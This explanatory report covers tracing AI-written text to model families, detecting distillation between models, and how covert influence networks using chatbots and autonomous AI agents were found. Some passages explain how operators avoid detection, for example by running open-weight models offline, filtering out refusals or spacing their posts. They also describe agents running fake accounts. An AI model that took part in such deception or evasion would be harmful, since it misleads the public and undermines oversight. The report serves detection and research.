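These pairs differ in several ways at once, including size, training data and post-training. To isolate the effect of fine-tuning, Modarres and colleagues changed a single model by controlled amounts. They multiplied the change $\Delta W$ that LoRA training adds to the original weights $W_0$ by a strength $\alpha$:

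$$W_\alpha = W_0 + \alpha\,\Delta W$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the model is the original, and at $\alpha = 1$ the adaptation has its full effect. If training moved a weight from 0.80 to 0.90, $\alpha = 0.2$ would put it at 0.82.

They adapted Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B separately to two collections of maths problems, using 1,200 training examples each time. They then ran each adapted model with the adaptation applied at seven strengths from 0.05 to 1. Every version answered the 799 general prompts from the main experiment. One set of classifiers compared each version with the original model, and another compared it with the next weaker version.

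| Comparison (word frequencies only) | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted model and original | 60% | 70% |
| Adapted model and next weaker version | 52% | 57% |

The figures are averages over all strengths and both maths collections. Accuracy in telling adapted models from the original rose as the adaptation grew stronger, while accuracy in telling neighbouring versions of Llama apart stayed close to 50% at most strengths. Fine-tuning therefore changes a fingerprint gradually. A developer could release a series of slightly adjusted models, each almost indistinguishable from the last, and end up with one that differs noticeably from the first.

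Training on maths slightly changed how the models answered every kind of request. The researchers did not test whether a classifier trained on the eight families would still assign the adapted models to the right family. It probably would after such light training, since even a classifier built to tell the adapted model from the original often failed. An operator who fine-tunes a model on thousands of real social media posts would probably change its writing much more, because this trains the model directly on style.

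### From student to teacher

Distillation may replace much of a student's own style with the teacher's. Ko and colleagues tested whether the student's texts identify the teacher. They used the version of ATLAS trained only on GPT, Claude and Gemini, and collected 1,997 texts from each of six public models whose publishers name the teacher.

The scoring differs from the one ATLAS uses for single texts, because a student belongs to none of the three families. For each family $k$, the software takes the text's average log-probability per token under the imitation, $s_k$, and subtracts the average under the unadapted base model, $s_0$. It compares this gain with the mean gain $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ on texts by Mistral and Llama models, which are also outside the three families:

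$$z_k(y) = \frac{s_k(y) - s_0(y) - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Suppose the Claude imitation gains 0.30 on a text and the GPT imitation gains 0.35. If gains on unrelated texts average 0.10 for Claude and 0.25 for GPT, with a standard deviation of 0.10 for both, the text scores 2 for Claude and 1 for GPT, measured in standard deviations above average. ATLAS attributes the text to Claude despite the GPT imitation's larger gain, because the GPT imitation makes almost any chatbot's text more probable.

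| Model the student started from | Teacher | Attributed to GPT | To Claude | To Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.2 | 93.6% | 5.3% | 1.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5 | 87.3% | 11.9% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8% | 92.9% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Claude Opus | 23.0% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.4% | 10.6% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6% | 6.1% | 63.3% |

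ATLAS attributed most of each student's texts to the right teacher's family. Random guessing would get all six students right once in 729 attempts. The best evidence that the teacher is responsible comes from the two students that started from Qwen3-8B. ATLAS attributed one mostly to GPT and the other mostly to Gemini, and that difference must come from their later training.

Ko and colleagues did not report ATLAS's scores for Qwen3-8B before distillation, which would show how much it already resembled GPT. Some resemblance is likely. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, reports that Alibaba researchers described in an April 2025 paper using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models. This earlier training may be why ATLAS attributed 31% of the Gemini student's texts to GPT.

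The test was also fairly easy, because at least two of the teachers, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, were the same versions that ATLAS had learned to imitate. ATLAS would probably do worse on students of newer teachers, since it is less accurate on the newer models themselves.

### Does resemblance show distillation?

Ko and colleagues then applied the same method to seven widely used Chinese models with no publicly established teacher. They did not assume that the developers had used distillation.

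| Model | Developer | Attributed to GPT | To Claude | To Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 41.5% | 27.8% | 30.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 90.6% | 9.3% | 0.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.AI | 31.5% | 63.6% | 4.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.AI | 15.2% | 84.7% | 0.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Moonshot | 14.8% | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo | MiniMax | 6.2% | 93.8% | 0.0% |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | 56.4% | 43.6% | 0.1% |

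Four of the seven resemble one family as strongly as the known students resemble their teachers. This is good evidence that Moonshot and MiniMax distilled Claude, and that DeepSeek distilled GPT, only if models that were not distilled seldom show such a resemblance. There are several reasons to think they often do.

ATLAS could attribute texts to only three model families. It attributed nearly all of Grok's texts to GPT, along with 59% to 73% of the texts by each of four South Korean models. Its rejection rule caught most texts by Falcon3 and Granite, two models with no reported distillation from the three families, but at most 0.4% of the texts by any of the seven Chinese models. For six models known to be distilled, the rate ranged from 0.6% to 30.2%. If a low rejection rate were a sign of distillation, the Chinese models would look more distilled than those six. Falcon3 and Granite are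 also small models from 2024, so the rule may be separating recent, polished assistants from older ones. A better control would be a large 2026 model whose developer is known not to have used any rival's output, but such a model may be hard to find.

Resemblance between two models' text also doesn't show which model was trained on the other. Sun and colleagues added Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on a lot of machine-written text, to their five chatbots. They left out each of the six models in turn and checked which of the others the classifier picked instead. It attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's replies and 76.0% of DeepSeek's to Phi-4. OpenAI cannot have distilled GPT-4o from Phi-4, which came out months later. When Claude or Gemini was left out, the classifier leaned strongly towards ChatGPT, so the same reasoning would imply that Anthropic and Google copied OpenAI.

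A model can also pick up a rival's style from chatbot text in its training data. Such text is now common on the web, and some people publish it in bulk. Sun and colleagues made Llama and Gemma write alike by training them on UltraChat, a public collection of ChatGPT dialogues. A model trained on it will pick up ChatGPT's style, even if its developer never sends OpenAI a request. Models may also have similar styles because companies reward similar answers in post-training, although it is unclear how much of the likeness this explains.

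Some of the "Claude" verdicts may also be errors by ATLAS, which wrongly attributed many texts by newer Gemini and GPT models to Claude in its main test. But Kimi's resemblance to Claude is probably real, because three strong language models also attributed nearly all of Kimi K3's texts to Claude in Desai and colleagues' experiment. That experiment did not examine the cause of the resemblance.

A developer may have trained its model on another model's output even if the two don't write alike. AsiaOne describes a 2024 project in which researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and used the bilingual examples to train a Qwen model. Researchers at the same university and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for coordinating programming agents. Training of this kind can transfer a skill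 without much of the teacher model's prose style.

### Testing for distillation directly

A proper test would compare the suspect with models known to be independent of the teacher. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, built such a test by training both distilled and independent models. They collected written reasoning from a teacher, Qwen2.5-7B, on 500 questions. They then trained 100 copies of a small Llama model, called shadow models, each on a random half of the questions. They trained 50 of the copies on the teacher's reasoning and the other 50 on reference answers alone.

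For each question, the test measures how probable the teacher's reasoning is under the suspect, and whether that value is more typical of the distilled copies or of the independent ones. It expresses the answer as the logarithm of a likelihood ratio and adds up the logarithms over all 500 questions to get a total, $\Lambda$. The p-value then depends on how many of the $M$ independent copies score at least as high as the suspect:

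$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{independent copies with } \Lambda \ge \Lambda_{\text{suspect}}\}}{M + 1}$$

If none of the 50 copies does, $p$ is 1/51, or about 0.02, the smallest value the test can give with that many. Single questions were weak evidence, with an AUC of 0.67, but the totals separated every distilled model from every independent one.

Training suspects on a paraphrase of the teacher's reasoning lowered their scores, though the test still flagged them all at a 5% significance level. The test's assumptions are more serious limits. The auditor needs questions that the suspect trained on, so the teacher's owner must usually find the suspect's requests in its own records. The shadow models must also go through the same training procedure as the suspect, which would be very expensive for a model the size of Kimi. The independent copies were trained only on reference answers. Chen and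 Du did not test a suspect that had learned from a different chatbot's reasoning, so the p-value does not rule out that explanation.

A teacher's owner can prepare for a dispute by watermarking the output. *TextSeal* (2026) calls a watermark radioactive if a student trained on marked text inherits it as a detectable preference for certain tokens. In one *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) experiment, a Llama 3 model inherited the watermark after training on 40,000 marked texts. The test also flagged students of an unmarked teacher slightly more often than its 1% target, so an auditor needs such students as controls. Detection can also take a lot of text. The method in *Watermark Basins* (2026) uses about a million tokens from each suspect model. An inherited watermark is more specific than a style because rivals are unlikely to produce it by accident, but marked text can also reach a developer through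 the web.

### The accusations against Chinese companies

Public accusations of distillation have relied on records of who used the American models. Just Security traces the accusations to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that by April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both accused Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distillation.

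In September 2026, the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published the most detailed accusation of this kind, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok through millions of requests. They describe proxy services that hid where requests came from, resellers that obscured users' details, and premium subscriptions that teams of developers bought in bulk and shared. The agencies do not appear to rely on stylistic evidence, and their account of DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun does not discuss how those companies' models write.

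The stylistic results only partly match these accusations. The agencies say Moonshot used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which fits Desai and colleagues' result. They also say MiniMax distilled both Claude and Gemini for its M2 model, yet ATLAS attributed almost none of the later M2.7 Turbo's texts to Gemini. The advisory also dates DeepSeek's extraction to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but two of the models it lists, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out later, in August and September 2025.

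Chinese officials had already answered the American complaint in July, at a meeting in Chengdu with US Commerce Department officials. A US official cited by AsiaOne said they defended distillation as a standard technique and were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their output to build competing models. The US official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A classifier cannot determine how much distillation contributed, and even a perfect match to Claude's style would not show whether a developer broke Anthropic's terms or trained on text that somebody else had published.

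### Tracing misuse of a fine-tuned open-weight model

The same gap between style and conduct affects investigations of covert campaigns. Suppose an operator downloads the Qwen model distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, runs it on a private computer and fills fifty accounts with its posts. If the posts were as long as the texts in Ko and colleagues' test, ATLAS would attribute about 93% of them to Claude. Anthropic would not find the posts in its usage records, because its models did not write them. At most it might find the requests that produced the distilled model's training data, but those came from whoever built that model, not from the operator.

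If a classifier attributes text to Claude but no matching record exists, an investigator should therefore consider that the text may come from an open-weight student model, as well as the possibility of a classifier error or a forgery. Identifying the student's starting model doesn't help find the operator either. Alibaba, for example, has no record of what people do with a downloaded copy of Qwen, and neither does the student's publisher.

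Light fine-tuning probably leaves the original model family recognisable, so a classifier that includes Qwen among its candidates could still identify a fine-tuned Qwen model. Investigators would then know not to expect a provider's usage records, but anyone able to download the model could still be the operator.

Investigators would have much better evidence if they seized the adapted copy itself along with the operator's computer. They could then calculate whether the posts are more probable under that copy than under the original model, using the kind of comparison that Radvand and colleagues analysed. The LoRA experiment suggests that a light adaptation changes each reply only slightly, so investigators would need many posts, and ideally the prompts too.

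## What have networks of AI-run accounts looked like, and how were they found?

Investigators seldom get access to an operator's computer. The first well-documented network of accounts that posted a chatbot's text was found because some of the posts were the chatbot's refusals to do what it was asked.

### Refusals posted by mistake

In 2023, Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer of Indiana University searched Twitter, now X, for "as an AI language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when it declined a request. A script that posts ChatGPT's replies to a fake account without review will post these refusals too. Some of the posts they found came from real people quoting ChatGPT, but others led to a network of 1,140 fake accounts, which Yang and Menczer called fox8 after one of the websites it promoted.

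*Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, from the Observatory on Social Media, describes accounts that used ChatGPT to write their posts, added stolen pictures, and replied to and retweeted one another. The accounts advertised suspicious cryptocurrency and news sites and spread harmful comments. Yang and Menczer found that these patterns of coordination revealed the accounts, while the best AI-text classifiers of the time could not distinguish them from human accounts.

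A refusal posted in earnest is almost conclusive evidence that a chatbot wrote the post. But it does not link two accounts to each other, because any careless ChatGPT user in 2023 could have posted the same words. Shared websites and mutual replies linked the fox8 accounts. Operators can also easily hide refusals by using a script to discard any reply that contains the phrase. The search would have missed operators who did this, so fox8 may have been unusually careless for its time.

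### What a provider can see

The company that runs a model can see much more than the finished text, including the operator's instructions and other requests. OpenAI regularly publishes cases built on such records. Four of the eight case studies in its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, covered covert influence operations.

Operators' routine office work can expose much that their posts do not. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes users who invented personas of Americans and Chinese immigrants to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States. The same users asked ChatGPT for code to automate log-ins and manage interactions on several platforms, and had it polish work reports that revealed the precautions they took to stay hidden.

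In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed an operation built around the International Burke Institute, which claimed to be a community of experts based in Israel and published a "sovereignty index" favorable to Russia. OpenAI's investigation began with AI-generated social media posts and led to users who wrote their prompts in Russian, connected through VPNs (services that hide a user's location), and told ChatGPT to remove linguistic clues that they were Russian. One of them also had ChatGPT design logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Türkiye, and repeatedly asked for Russian summaries of what the channels posted. Only some of those channels mentioned the institute, so an outsider would have struggled to connect them all.

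ChatGPT wrote posts promoting the institute's articles, but not the articles themselves. OpenAI checked 36 articles that the website linked to its supposed experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name. Real scholars wrote most of the text on those pages, so an AI-text detector would have correctly classified it as human-written.

One article referred to Germany's former government of Social Democrats, Greens and liberals as "the Svetofor coalition". Germans call that alliance the traffic-light coalition, after the parties' colours, and "svetofor" means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. OpenAI concluded that the article was probably a machine translation of a Slavic text. The phrase is a clue to the writer's language, but it doesn't help identify which model, if any, the writer used.

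Meta found the operation's accounts on Facebook and Instagram after reviewing information OpenAI had shared. According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), the company removed seven Facebook accounts, nine Pages and eight Instagram accounts that targeted Western audiences, especially in France.

Only about 200 accounts followed the Pages, and about 200 followed the Instagram accounts. The personas included analysts and investigative journalists, and AI-generated photos and videos showed the same nonexistent people. Meta might easily have missed such a small network without the tip.

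On 8 October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more cases, which OpenAI named "Dark Clark" (Russian) and "Bogus Bylines" (Iranian). The Russian operators ran a Social Research Center that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators recruited local people who apparently did the research in good faith, and that these recruits wrote much of what the center published. The operation mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America.

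The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, and also to create fake leaked documents, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The reports described the center, which the operators seem to have controlled through an invented person called Mia Clark. Analyzing the center's research could not have exposed the operation, because unsuspecting people wrote much of it. OpenAI could connect the center to Russia because the operators wrote these reports in ChatGPT.

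OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category 5 on the Brookings Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. It is the first operation OpenAI has disrupted at that level. OpenAI had earlier placed the Burke Institute at the low end of Category 3. The operators claimed that news outlets had picked up their false stories. People reporting to a superior have a reason to exaggerate, so such claims need to be checked against what the outlets published.

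In the Iranian case, operators used ChatGPT to edit and pitch nearly 100 articles, which real outlets published under invented journalists' names, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026). A detector might have shown an editor that a model had polished one of these articles, but models also polish many honest submissions.

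Records at one company can also help expose an operator who uses another company's model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed earlier that year to the actor behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted in 2024. OpenAI found the link using details Anthropic had published. Model attribution alone would not have given investigators a reason to connect the two cases.

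Anthropic has also found operators using its models for planning. The propaganda researcher DiResta (2026) reports in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns.

### Campaigns run by agents

Operators who run a downloaded model leave no such records with a provider. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a New York Times investigation carried by ChinaTechNews, described campaigns run this way. Officials and security researchers attributed one to the Iranian state, one to the Chinese state and two to private Israeli companies.

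The Iranian accounts, which had nearly 80,000 followers, posed as ordinary Americans in large cities, tagged journalists and politicians, and spread memes and criticism of Republicans. Meta describes what is almost certainly the same network, with four Facebook accounts, 31 Instagram accounts and about 79,400 followers on Instagram. The personas were activists, students and graphic designers in cities such as Washington, San Diego and Atlanta, and the operators connected only through American and Canadian proxy or hosting servers. Meta found the network through an internal investigation.

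A Meta spokesperson told Axios that the network's approaches to prominent politicians and news organisations all failed, and called the network's engagement "meaningful but limited" (Combat Antisemitism Movement, *Meta Removes Iran-Linked Network That Faked American Personas*, 2026).

It is unclear how much of this the AI agents did. Officials told The New York Times that agents handled every stage of such campaigns, from opening accounts to coordinating messages. Meta says only that AI generated some of the Iranian network's content. A few people could run the network's 35 accounts by hand. The officials may have had intelligence that Meta lacked or did not publish.

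Officials gave few details of the Chinese campaign. They said it experimented with the same combination of agents and open models, according to *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026), a summary of the investigation.

IntelEye is a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware firm NSO Group. A US security official said its agents created thousands of accounts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. The accounts commented on Israel's coming elections and posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu.

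The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) reports a different version of events from IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek. He said the company bought 10,000 existing accounts and handed them to agents running on the Chinese model DeepSeek, but only about 1,000 worked. He described the project as defensive research into how people could misuse poorly protected models, and conceded that IntelEye should have told the platforms. Posting on both sides of an election is consistent with either a test or an attempt to inflame an argument.

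Meta said it had detected and removed most of the linked accounts. How a platform might have detected them depends partly on whether IntelEye bought the accounts or the agents opened them. Accounts bought from one seller may share registration details, while newly opened ones may have been created in a burst.

### Networks found through behaviour

Meta removes networks of accounts that act together while misleading people about who runs them, which it calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour. It bases these decisions on what the accounts do, regardless of what they post. Every network in its August report used generative AI in some form, but Meta says it identified them through behavioural signals, technical indicators and network analysis.

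The largest network by number of accounts was run by an Israeli influence-for-hire business and had 215 Facebook and 1,044 Instagram accounts. Its main accounts posed as local news sources, religious organisations and activists, and about 248,000 accounts followed the ones on Instagram. Clusters of automated accounts posted AI-written comments tailored to each post to make the main accounts look popular. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child".

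The business probably served several clients. It criticised candidates before France's municipal elections, spread partisan content in Togo and Gabon, and aimed a small cluster of bots at New York's mayoral campaign. These campaigns used the same tactics, though their messages would have given an investigator little reason to connect them. The commenting software also sent its requests to an AI company's platform, so the company may have records of them.

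In another network, which Meta traced to a Ukrainian expatriate in Bulgaria, language models wrote a different article for each fake local news site. But one group of accounts spreading the articles posted identical messages in very short succession, which suggested that a script was posting them.

Meta concludes that behavioural detection still works against AI-enabled operations, but it bases this on the networks it caught, and the number that escaped is unknown. Meta also has an interest in appearing able to police its platforms.

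### Fewer posts and more convincing accounts

*More Sophistication, Less Slop*, by the contractor Two Six Technologies, reports that pro-Russian and pro-Chinese inauthentic accounts on X halved their post volumes between 2024 and 2026. Each side had between 5,000 and 11,000 active accounts throughout.

The accounts also became more varied and behaved more like people. The share of original posts with images more than quadrupled among pro-Russian accounts and doubled among pro-Chinese ones. Pro-Russian accounts used a median of six languages, up from two, which the company says is probably due to AI translation. Accounts posted more slowly, and more of the pro-Russian ones stopped posting for a long stretch each day, as people do when they sleep.

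Two Six Technologies published these findings to promote a longer report, and it has a commercial interest in claiming that hostile accounts are getting harder to spot because it offers to find them. Its models had an average precision of 86%, so about one in seven of the accounts they flagged was a false positive. The company also inferred much of AI's role from changes in the posts. If the models more often miss accounts that behave like people, the trends may partly reflect which accounts the models can still catch.

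The company found little sign that operators were using agents to create accounts. This does not contradict the reporting on Iran and IntelEye, because the study covered only pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts. It also left out short-lived accounts and those that discuss another country's politics without mentioning Russia, China or Ukraine, so it could have missed a Chinese copy of the Iranian network.

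Most of the accounts had almost no audience, typically receiving one like, share or other response for every 3 to 50 posts. Each year, about 15 pro-Russian accounts with tens of thousands of followers averaged 17 to 22 responses per post. This pattern fits DiResta's assessment that generative AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of influence campaigns, but that whether the campaigns change public opinion remains in question. The operation OpenAI rated highest, Dark Clark, relied heavily on human researchers.

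### How many cases did style solve?

None of these investigators credits a stylistic classifier with discovering a network. The closest case is the Burke Institute, where OpenAI started from AI-generated posts but has not said that it recognised them by their style. The writing helped in other ways in two cases. Refusals posted by fox8 accounts explicitly identified their source, and the word "Svetofor" suggested the language of an original text.

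This count probably understates how useful stylistic evidence is. AI providers and platforms published most of the cases, and they need stylistic evidence less because they have account data that outsiders lack. Networks that can be detected only by their style might still be undiscovered.

When operators switch to open-weight models on their own computers, investigators can no longer see the language and instructions of their prompts, their work reports, or the kind of requests that tied a dozen Telegram channels to one user. Refusals also become rarer, because operators can switch off a model's safeguards. If the operators in these cases had done this, Meta would have had no tip from OpenAI about the Burke Institute, and Dark Clark's internal reports would have stayed on the operators' machines.

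Platforms still have records of log-ins, devices and connections between accounts. They can close the accounts, as Meta did with most of IntelEye's, but no company can cut off the operator's access to the model, so the operator can keep using it with new accounts.

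## Can behaviour and timing show that accounts are coordinated?

Investigators outside a platform can't see its log-in records, only what accounts post publicly, when they post it and what they link to. They therefore look for accounts whose public behaviour is more alike than chance would explain. Such similarity can show that accounts act together, but it doesn't by itself show that one operator controls them.

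### From shared traces to a network

Pacheco and colleagues proposed the general framework for this work, which links accounts into a network when their behaviour is unexpectedly similar, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis explain in *TeleTwin* (2026). An analysis on these lines has five steps:

1. Choose a trace, such as links, hashtags, near-identical wording or posting times.
2. For every pair of accounts, count how often the traces coincide, and adjust for how much each account posts.
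3. Draw a network in which every account is a point and every pair's similarity is a link.
4. Remove the links that are no stronger than chance would produce.
5. Read off the clusters of accounts that are still connected.

Suppose an investigator chooses posting times and divides two weeks into 10,080 windows of two minutes. Accounts A, B and C post 36, 64 and 100 times, and D, a news feed, posts 900 times, never twice in one window. Antonakaki and Ioannidis weight each pair by

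$$w_{ij} = \frac{c_{ij}}{\sqrt{n_i n_j}}$$

where $c_{ij}$ is the number of coincidences and $n_i$ is the number of posts by account $i$. If the accounts posted independently and at random times, the expected number of coincidences would be $n_i n_j / 10{,}080$.

| Pair | Shared windows | Expected by chance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 0.2 | 0.17 |
| A and C | 9 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| B and C | 8 | 0.6 | 0.10 |
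| A and D | 3 | 3.2 | 0.02 |
| B and D | 5 | 5.7 | 0.02 |
| C and D | 10 | 8.9 | 0.03 |

C and D coincide most often only because D posts so much. D's three links are about as strong as chance would produce, and removing them leaves A, B and C as a cluster. Each account's link weights add up to 0.33 for A, 0.29 for B, 0.28 for C and 0.07 for D. Antonakaki and Ioannidis rank accounts in much the same way, by the sum of each one's five strongest links. When they first tried raw counts, large ordinary channels ranked above the coordinated ones.

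The estimate of how many coincidences would occur by chance is the weakest part of the calculation. If all four accounts posted only during the same eight hours of the day, the expected numbers would triple, though eight coincidences between A and B would still be far more than 0.7. Shared news is harder to allow for. In the Telegram data that Antonakaki and Ioannidis collected, about one in ten reposts came within about two minutes of the original, so fast reactions to the same post are ordinary there. A, B and C could be one person's sockpuppets, or three friends who use the same scheduling tool.

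People also see patterns in timing that aren't there. According to viral claims, strikes on the data centres of Yandex, a Russian technology company, had silenced Russian bots. The claims involved Germany's AfD, the American MAGA movement and Reform UK. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* checked them and found no notable decline in activity.

### What a language model changes

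Before chatbots, campaigns with hidden operators were often easy to recognise. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* reports very similar patterns in campaigns on several continents. It attributes the similarity to the use of hired posters, who, unlike real activists, have little motive to invent distinctive personas or vary what their accounts do.

A language model can give every account its own voice and word every message differently, so searching for copied text won't reveal the coordination. The Weizenbaum Institute suggests that elaborate content and sophisticated disguise hint at an actor with more resources, but this inference is weaker now that language models let actors with few resources produce both.

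Rewording posts doesn't change when they go out, what they are about or which accounts publish them. The operator has to change each of those separately, and some are harder to change than others. A script can easily spread posts over several hours or leave out a link. But a campaign for a candidate has to keep posting about that candidate, and accounts with a history and followers take time to build, so operators tend to reuse them. Alliance4Europe's *Hungarian elections report CIB Network* (2026) describes how accounts that investigators had flagged before the Dutch elections reappeared before the Hungarian elections in spring 2026.

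### Testing the signals on campaigns with known members

These methods are hard to evaluate because outsiders rarely know which accounts were coordinated. Antonakaki and Ioannidis got around this by creating their own campaigns. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels, which are one-way feeds to subscribers, covering the wars in Gaza and between Israel and Iran from March to August 2025. They then used the model Qwen2.5-72B to write posts for 5, 10 or 20 invented channels and added these to the collected messages without publishing them.

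Each invented channel imitated the style of a real one. It posted ten ordinary messages a day and, in most versions, four that pushed a fictional claim, such as that a made-up relief group was diverting aid convoys. The researchers generated 20 combinations of wording, timing, links, language and number of channels, three times each. The table gives AUCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Signal | What counts as a match | Where it worked | Where it failed or weakened |
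|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Same text within an hour | Copied posts (perfect) | Reworded posts (0.36–0.53) |
| Shared links | Same link within an hour | Posts with the campaign's link (perfect) | Posts without it (uninformative) |
| Timing | Same two-minute windows more often than activity predicts | Posts within five minutes of each other (0.95–0.97) | Posts spread over six hours (0.42–0.54) |
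| Similar words | Largely the same words and word pairs within six hours | Reworded posts about an invented organisation (0.86–0.93) | Vague claims with no distinctive name (0.74–0.80); only five channels (0.63) |
| Similar meaning | Close embeddings within six hours | Every campaign with four posts a day (1.00) | One vague post a day (0.87–0.94) |

An operator can defeat the first three signals with almost no effort. Similarity of meaning is much harder to avoid, because the posts have to make the same claim. The embedding places an English post near its Russian translation, so campaigns that mixed the two languages were as easy to find as campaigns in a single language.

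Posting less often hid the campaign better than rewording did. An AUC of 0.94 means that about 12 of 195 ordinary channels rank above a typical campaign channel, which is enough to fill a list of the ten most suspicious. With one post a day, on average only one of the top ten channels belonged to the campaign when each channel reworded the claim, and 0.3 when each restated it in its borrowed voice.

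Lowering the threshold until it caught 80% of those last campaigns also flagged 16.6% of the ordinary channels, or about four innocent channels for every guilty one. The errors fell mainly on channels that relay the same sources. The lower threshold wrongly flagged 29% of the channels that compile open-source intelligence, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones, although some of these groups had only a handful of members.

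Real campaigns may be easier or harder to find than these. The invented channels were new, whereas real operators often use old accounts. One model wrote all of the invented channels' ordinary posts in response to the same day's headlines, which may have made the channels more alike and easier to detect.

### A simulated Telegram

TeleTwin's "twin" is a simulation of the same channels. The Qwen model simulates 100 of them, each with the real channel's description, eight of its posts as examples, and its usual posting rhythm. Every simulated hour, the model reads recent messages and selects what to write or forward. The simulation also replays the real messages of 20 government and state media channels, which bring news of the war to the others.

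Antonakaki and Ioannidis set up the simulation using the spring data and tested it on the summer data. The simulated daily number of messages about the conflict correlated with the real number at 0.86, compared with 0.64 for a statistical model that only scales activity up when the official channels post more. But on the first day of the war between Israel and Iran, the simulated volume rose to 2.2 times its usual level, while the real volume rose to 10.6 times. A classifier could tell simulated posts from real ones with an AUC of 0.96.

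When the researchers put campaigns into the simulation, every detector failed. The detector based on similarity of meaning had found the same kind of campaign perfectly among real messages, but in the simulation its AUC was about 0.6. The main reason was that the ordinary simulated channels resembled one another about 40 times as much as real ones did, by the detector's measure. The campaign channels also posted about 45 ordinary messages a day instead of ten, which diluted their campaign messages.

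Antonakaki and Ioannidis take this as a warning about platforms where many ordinary people write with AI. The factor of 40 probably exaggerates the danger, since one model simulated every channel and all the channels drew on the same official news, whereas people use several models for many purposes. The direction still seems right, because a campaign is harder to detect when ordinary posts are more alike.

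A measure of similarity can't separate a campaign's members from the people it has convinced. In the simulation, ordinary channels that followed a campaign channel began to repeat its claim in their own words. In each of two runs, 11 of the roughly 65 ordinary channels that the detector wrongly flagged had done this.

### Adding up uncertain verdicts on AI text

Another approach is to run an AI-text detector on thousands of posts at once and look for bursts, since detectors are unreliable on a single short post. Suppose 200 posts an hour mention a topic and 20 of them are machine-written. A detector that catches 80% of machine posts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones will flag about 25 posts, give or take three or four. If a campaign adds 60 machine posts in one hour, the number of flags rises to about 73. This burst is unmistakable, although the detector is no more reliable on any single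 post. A campaign of five posts would add only about four flags, hardly more than the usual variation.

*Lost in Transformation*, an earlier study from the University of Münster, also found by experiment that unreliable classifiers can reveal a campaign if it spreads a large amount of artificial content at the same time. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026), also from Münster, developed the idea further. Grimme embedded GPT-generated messages in streams of real posts and compared several detectors, of which a version of RoBERTa performed best. Adding up the detector's classifications by time, user and topic revealed clear patterns from the synthetic campaigns.

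Applied to posts from the 2024 US presidential election, the method showed increasing amounts of AI-generated content and of coordinated activity across users, time windows and emerging topics. The synthetic campaigns are stronger evidence because Grimme knew which messages belonged to them, and nobody has such a list for the election. More people were also using chatbots to write their own posts by then, so a rise in AI text on a popular topic need not come from a campaign. The detector may also make the same mistake across a whole topic. If it misclassifies a widely quoted press release as machine text, every post quoting it could be counted as AI-generated, which would look like a burst of AI activity.

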